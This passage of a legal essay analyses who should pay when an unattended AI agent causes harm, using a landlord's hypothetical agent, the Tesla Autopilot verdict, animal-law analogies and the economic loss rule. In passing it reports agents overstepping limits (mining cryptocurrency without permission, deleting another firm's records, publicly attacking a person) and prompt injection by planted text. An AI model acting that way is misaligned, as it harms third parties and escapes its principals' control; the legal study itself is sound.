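The Act's immunity is from prosecution. Victims claim compensation under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay first and lets it recover from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The policy can exclude the owner's own injuries if he tampered with the software or skipped an update he knew was critical to safety. In 2025 the government aimed to have the whole 2024 scheme working in the second half of 2027.

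*Benavides v. Tesla* involved a system that still required the driver to watch the road. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Tesla's Autopilot available when he dropped his phone. As he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

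The family and Angulo argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled, and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025).

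In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, but would not reduce them if it counts the full $129 million.

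Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive damages because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is a fair point about punishment but a weaker one about compensation, because a company can still be at fault when the driver is more at fault. The brief described in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would make manufacturers adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

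The two systems suggest a way to divide liability for AI agents. A deployer that sells an agent to run a building unattended is like the British self-driving entity, and should have to plan for a user who never answers. If it sells an assistant that needs approval for each step, it looks more like Tesla, and the user shares the fault. But the user's share shouldn't be too large, because Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that an approval button is a weak safeguard.

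Britain has a regulator to decide which cars may drive themselves. No equivalent body authorises AI agents, so a court would have to work out from advertisements and set-up screens whether the deployer invited people to leave the agent unsupervised.

### The case for and against each candidate

Mara chose to use an agent and benefits from it. She knows things the companies don't, such as that there is a flat below the boiler, and she can have a plumber fit a flow limit. The tenant knows her name and address. If users like her never paid, some would connect agents to things no agent should control.

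On the other hand, she cannot inspect or change the model, and she can do nothing from a hospital bed. Her supplier's terms may say that she is responsible for everything the agent does. The tenant never agreed to those terms, so they cannot stop him from suing the supplier, but they might let the supplier recover from Mara what it pays him. The Singapore group worried that users with little bargaining power would end up bearing most of the risk this way.

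The deployer knows what the agent is for and chose the model, the tools and the default settings. It also receives complaints from many landlords, so one landlord's complaint may alert it to a problem that affects the others, and it can shut off a single account at any hour. But it may be a small company with few assets. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle", because they may have to compensate customers and strangers for a fault in a model and be unable to recover the money from the model's developer.

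Only the developer can change how the model behaves, and it usually has the most money. Rane (2026) argues that people cannot be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and that foreseeing it depends largely on how diligently its creators look for it, which they have little incentive to do. Strict liability would give them that incentive, because they would have to pay for the harm whether or not they had looked.

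The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for developers in another model bill, but the bill's narrow scope shows how hard it is to apply the idea generally. It covers only catastrophic harm, which excludes Mara's $70,000 case, and only models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It exempts deployers and users, and like California's AB 316 it rules out the defence that the model acted on its own.

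For ordinary losses, the best objection to treating the developer as the keeper is that it did not choose how the model would be used. A general-purpose model is part of thousands of products, and its developer can't test it with each of them. Courts have sometimes judged automated systems by what their programmer knew. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault caused cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the majority asked what the programmer of B2C2's trading software had known when he wrote it. The IMDA group doubted that this would work for agents, which can make choices that no programmer ever considered. But where a model is free to download and nobody can identify who is running it, the developer may be the only party left to sue.

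While the user is unconscious, the deployer is the strongest candidate for keeper, because it can see enough detail to notice the problem and has fine enough control to stop it. It should pay the victim first and then recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault, or from Mara if she was. This follows the British insurer's role and the arrangement the Singapore group considered. Compulsory insurance would pay victims when the deployer has no money.

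### Dividing the $70,000

| Approach | The flood ($30,000) | The deleted records ($40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Deployer and developer each owe the whole sum if the agent or its model was defective | Nothing |
| English law, as the taskforce describes it | Whoever was careless; otherwise the tenant bears it | Whoever was careless, if the court compensates purely financial loss; otherwise the firm bears it |
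| The shares in *Benavides* | Mara $20,100, the companies $9,900 | Mara $26,800, the companies $13,200 |
| Deployer pays first | Deployer, which can recover from the others | The same |

The shares in *Benavides* would be unfair to Mara, because McGee was awake and doing something else when he should have been watching the road, whereas any fault of Mara's came before her accident. The tenant could also lose $20,100 under those shares if Mara had no money and each defendant owed only its own part, as in Florida.

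If the deployer sold the agent for unattended use and offered no flow limit and no shutdown when the user went silent, it should bear the whole $30,000. If the set-up screen offered Mara a flow limit and she declined it, an even split would be defensible, because the deployer could have switched the limit on by default. If the developer changed the model on day two, the deployer should be able to recover most of its payment from the developer, unless the deployer passed on the new version without testing it.

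In the variant, Mara's share depends largely on what she did after the agent first opened a valve wrongly. If she told the deployer and it did nothing, her share should be small, because the deployer knew about the fault and could have fixed it. If she told nobody and left the agent in control, she should pay most of the $30,000.

Liability for the deleted records depends more on what happened on day three. If the tenant phoned the deployer about the flood, the deployer had two days to pause an agent it knew was malfunctioning and whose owner wasn't answering. If it did nothing, it should owe the firm the full $40,000. If nobody called and nothing in the logs looked wrong, the firm would have to show that the deployer should never have given a heating and booking agent the power to delete another business's files.

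## How far an AI agent resembles an animal or a lent thing

The word "keeper" comes from animal law, so calling Mara or her supplier the keeper assumes that an AI agent is enough like an ox or a dog for the old rules to make sense. Applying negligent entrustment treats the agent as more like a gun or a car. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, suggested treating especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like a pet wolf, and systems with a good safety record like a Chihuahua. He also considered treating AI systems like employees, children, companies or prisoners, and expected people to choose among these analogies partly according to how sceptical they were of AI.

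### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock has since taken the dog comparison much further with two Harvard colleagues, Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. Their framework, which he explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* in July 2026, grades agents on dangerousness and domesticity. An agent is more dangerous if, for example, it has access to money. Weinstock uses "domesticity" to mean an agent's relationship to a responsible party, or how far anyone can control it.

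| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a discount the airline did not want to honour | Pit bull: an AI system used by the military |
| No clear owner | Fox: the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh | Wolf: an agent that can empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. Weinstock thinks AI wolves are possible because there may one day be thousands of layers of agents reporting to one another, with no way of tracing harm back to a person. He also describes strays, which are agents that somebody started for a task, forgot about and left running after it ended.

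He would like the law to tame the wolves and foxes. A bank's website could refuse any agent that lacks the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. A workshop at the Berkman Klein Center discussed a similar idea, "license plates" for agents, and how anonymous they should be.

The framework helps decide whether a victim has anyone to sue, but not what that person should owe. Scherer's pet wolf has an owner who is strictly liable, so it would belong with the pit bulls in Weinstock's table, because he calls an agent wild when nobody answers for it, whereas the common law calls an animal wild because of its species. His fox, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, is also a doubtful example. It had an operator all along, who came forward anonymously, but it carried nothing that identified him.

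Mara's agent is hard to classify because it meets only one of the two conditions of domesticity when she loses consciousness. Her tenant knows whom to sue, but she has no control over the agent. An identifying tag, like an animal's collar, would therefore need to name her substitute as well as her. If Mara died and her account stayed open, the agent would be like a stray animal, and the substitute's name would be more urgently needed than hers.

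### Where the animal comparison holds

An ox sees a cow and charges without anyone telling it to. AI agents also act unprompted on what they detect. IMDA mentions one that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

Animals and AI agents are also both hard to predict. The UK taskforce's January 2026 draft defined AI as technology that is autonomous. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, this meant that the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning in between is opaque, and the user has limited control over the result. A horse fits this description quite well. It is therefore odd that the draft also said the law had never needed to deal with autonomy except in humans, since the *Animals Act 1971* makes keepers liable for the acts of their animals.

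The third similarity is that somebody benefits from keeping the animal or the agent, and that benefit is one of the main reasons for making a keeper pay. An agent, though, benefits several parties. Mara saves time, the deployer collects a subscription and the developer charges the deployer for using the model. IMDA's group thought it relevant whether each party bears risk in proportion to its benefit. On that view, the comparison supports spreading the loss more widely than animal law usually does.

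### An animal that can read

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares AI systems with domestic animals, whose acts the law imputes to their owners, but notes that AI systems also show sophisticated reasoning. A research agent, the paper's example, needs more discretion than an ox because it decides for itself which sources to trust and how to resolve conflicts between them, while its user decides what the research is for.

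No one could tell an ox that goring was against the law, but some researchers want to build AI agents that know the law and obey it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines a law-following AI as one that refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Refusing illegal means matters more when the principal is away, because her orders were probably lawful.

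Unlike the owner of an ox, the people behind an AI agent can instruct it in words, and it seems fair to expect them to do so. If one sentence in the agent's instructions would probably have saved the firm's records, leaving it out looks careless. But an instruction, like a dog's training, only makes an accident less likely, as PocketOS found. A sensible owner would still chain a trained dog near a busy road, and it seems just as sensible to limit what an agent is able to do where a mistake could cause serious harm.

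The ability to follow rules also makes an agent more like an employee, though a court would still have to decide whether software can commit a wrong.

Weinstock thinks that, because AI systems learn from human writing, they may take account of how the law treats them, and that lawmakers should show they have considered AI's role. This is speculative and would be a poor reason for choosing one compensation rule over another.

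### The same fault in ten thousand buildings

Because a fault in an AI model is in every copy, many landlords' agents may fail in the same way at the same moment.

Copies of an AI agent can all fail at once, which makes a large difference to anyone who has to insure them. Suppose 10,000 buildings use the same agent as Mara's, each has a 0.5% chance of a flood over the winter, and each flood costs $30,000. If the floods are independent, there will be about 50, and rarely more than 70. An insurer that charged each landlord $150 would collect $1.5 million, enough to cover an average winter. But if an update makes every copy misread its temperature sensor on the same cold night and every building floods, the damage is $300 million, or two hundred winters' worth of premiums.

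Insurers can cover dog owners because dogs do not all bite on the same day. Copies of an AI agent can all fail at once, so their insurers would need much larger reserves, or a limit on how many customers they cover who use the same model. If one fault made the agents of 10,000 landlords cause harm on the same night, suing the landlords would do little to prevent a recurrence, since none of them could have found or repaired the fault. The company that supplied the agent could repair every copy at once, which no dog breeder can do for a breed. The more copies there are, the stronger the case for making the supplier pay first.

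Agents also change in ways that animals do not. The camel that an English court classed as domestic in 1940 was much like a camel today, but a court that classified an AI model might have to reclassify it after the next update. Even without an update, an agent like Weinstock's Pomeranian becomes more like a pit bull once someone gives it a bank password. It would make more sense to classify an agent by what it had the power to do on the day of the harm than by the name of its model.

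### Fences

A farmer can see which fields his cattle might reach, and his neighbours know that he keeps cattle. An AI agent with an internet connection has no fixed set of people it might affect. Hugging Face, for example, could hardly have prepared for agents from an OpenAI test it did not know about.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a fence is a login page, and courts have begun to decide who may let an agent past one. PYMNTS reports that in March a federal court temporarily barred a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI company, from Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had asked the agent to log in and shop for them, but Amazon had not agreed, and the court held that the customers' permission was not enough. The dispute then went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

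The same reasoning applies to land, where a hotel guest can't invite a farmer to graze his cows on the hotel's lawn. If the ruling stands, an agent could be trespassing even when it does exactly what its user wants, and the website's owner could compare it to straying livestock.

### A gun waits for someone to fire it

A lent thing usually does harm only when someone uses it, as with the gun in *Dixon v Bell*, which was harmless until a girl picked it up. Negligent entrustment is therefore mostly about the borrower, such as whether he was drunk or too young. An AI agent that runs unattended has no borrower and can do harm while everyone connected with it is asleep.

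Sometimes an agent is just a tool. If a user dictates an email and tells the agent to send it, the user is responsible for its content. *Acting with AI* calls this pure tool use, and would apply the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings to any accident. The taskforce also expected in its draft that courts would in many cases treat AI as a tool used by whoever controls it.

Cofone (2018) objects to treating AI agents as either tools or people. He places them on a continuum between the two according to their emergence (roughly, how far their behaviour goes beyond what anyone programmed), their physical embodiment, and their social valence (how far people respond to them as social beings). This seems right, but the same agent can also move along the continuum during a day, for example from sending one dictated email at noon to choosing its own methods for forty tasks at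 midnight.

So a court would do better to classify what the agent was doing when the harm happened. If Mara had programmed the valve to open at four in the morning on day three, the flood would be her own delayed act, and her coma would be irrelevant. But the agent decided to open the valve without being told to, so the animal rules are a better guide to the flood than the rules about guns and cars.

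### The ox in the stadium

The comparison with a gun fits better when an outsider deliberately makes an agent do harm, for example by planting text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its principal.

The Mishnah discusses an ox that has been made to fight. According to the *Babylonian Talmud*, such an ox is not put to death if it kills a person in the stadium, because Exodus speaks of an ox that gores, not one that people goaded into goring. The ruling covers only the fate of the ox, not whether its owner must pay.

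Modern law on provoked dogs does not help an agent's principal much. The Illinois statute does not hold an owner strictly liable to a victim who provoked the dog, because the victim brought the bite on himself. But the person who misdirects an agent is seldom the one harmed. If a stranger tricked Mara's agent into wiping the neighbouring firm's records, the firm would have provoked nothing, like a child bitten by a dog that someone else had teased.

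A stranger who provokes an agent into causing harm ought to pay for it. Mulheron notes that a person who incites his own animal to attack someone commits trespass, with the animal as his weapon. But the stranger may be impossible to find, and in England the victim would then have to rely on the exception for suppliers that could and should have prevented the misuse. The stadium example suggests when that exception ought to apply, because whoever puts an ox in an arena knows that people will goad it. A company that lets an agent read messages from strangers should likewise expect some of them to be hostile, which suggests that the exception ought to apply if the company also gives the agent the power to delete other people's records.

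AI agents also differ from animals in scale. A person can goad only one ox at a time, but the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a security flaw in one platform that would have let an attacker silently change the instructions going to thousands of agents.

### Money, data and reputation

Oxen gore, cattle trample and guns wound, so the rules about them mostly concern injured people and damaged property. AI agents often do other kinds of harm. Even the Air Canada chatbot, the mildest animal in Weinstock's table, promised a discount, which a dog cannot do.

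Shambaugh's case falls outside the animal rules for the same reason. He would have to rely on defamation, which does not require physical damage but does require a person who can be held responsible for the words. Freshfields says that under English law a person is more likely to be held responsible if they adopt an AI system's output or publish it without adequate oversight. An operator who let an agent post on a public blog without reading the posts seems to fit this description.

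Lost money is a harder case. Ward Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* on economic harm (American Law Institute 2018), defines a pure economic loss in *The Economic Loss Rule* (2016) as a loss of money without any injury to the victim or damage to his property. If a lorry driver carelessly destroys a bridge and a restaurant on the far side loses its customers, the bridge's owner can sue the driver, but the restaurant can't. Likewise, if a careless bystander breaks a ship's propeller, a merchant who was about to hire the ship cannot recover his lost profits from the bystander.

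The main reason is that financial losses spread. One broken bridge can hurt every business in the district, their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers. If all of them could sue, a moment's carelessness could cost the driver an unlimited amount, and some people might give up useful activities for fear of such liability. Farnsworth adds that the victims can often protect themselves. The restaurant can insure against interruptions to its business, and the merchant can sue the shipowner if they had a contract. Economists have also suggested that one restaurant's loss is usually another's gain, but courts have not relied on this reason.

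English law draws the line in a similar place. In *Spartan Steel* (Court of Appeal, 1972), contractors digging up a road damaged a cable and cut off power to a Birmingham steel factory for 14 hours. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the steel it could not make during the rest of the power cut, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property.

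This explains why Mara's tenant is much better off than her neighbour. The flood ruined the tenant's belongings, so if he can establish that Mara or a supplier is liable, he can recover the value of the belongings and the cost of a hotel while the flat dries out. The firm lost records, and what it can recover depends on details unrelated to how badly the agent behaved.

| What the agent did | What kind of loss the firm suffered | Can it recover in negligence? |
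|---|---|---|
| Flooded the firm's office and ruined its paper bookings ledger | Property damage | Yes, probably including the bookings it lost as a result |
| Deleted the records from the firm's own computer | Disputed | Uncertain |
| Deleted the records from a booking company's server | Money only | Probably not |

The distinction is hard to defend because the firm loses the same bookings in each case. Wilde (2025), in *Horizons of pure economic loss*, argues that rigid lines between physical and financial harm do not suit information technology. Wilde's example is the Post Office scandal, where faults in Fujitsu's accounting system made it look as though British postmasters had lost or stolen money, and some went to prison. The Post Office owned the system, so the law would class most of the postmasters' losses as purely economic. Wilde thinks they could still have a claim against Fujitsu,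 even under the narrow English exception for a defendant who has taken on responsibility towards the victim, because Fujitsu designed the system for them to use.

Mara's neighbour could not easily use that exception, because nobody designed her agent for the firm or invited the firm to rely on it. The firm's best argument is that the reasons for the rule hardly apply, since there is one victim, the loss is a definite $40,000, and no contract between the firm and Mara had dealt with the risk. Farnsworth says that courts should approach new kinds of case without a presumption either way. An agent that deletes a stranger's records directly is also not much like a lorry that knocks down somebody else's bridge. A defendant could reply that the firm could have kept a backup.

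A court that accepted the firm's argument would also have to consider the other copies of the agent. If the same fault deleted the records of 10,000 firms in one night, and their customers and suppliers lost money too, the court would face the spreading liability that the rule is meant to prevent. A legislature could draw the line more precisely by letting the owner of deleted data recover, but not everyone who depended on it. Congress has already changed the rule for oil spills, in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.
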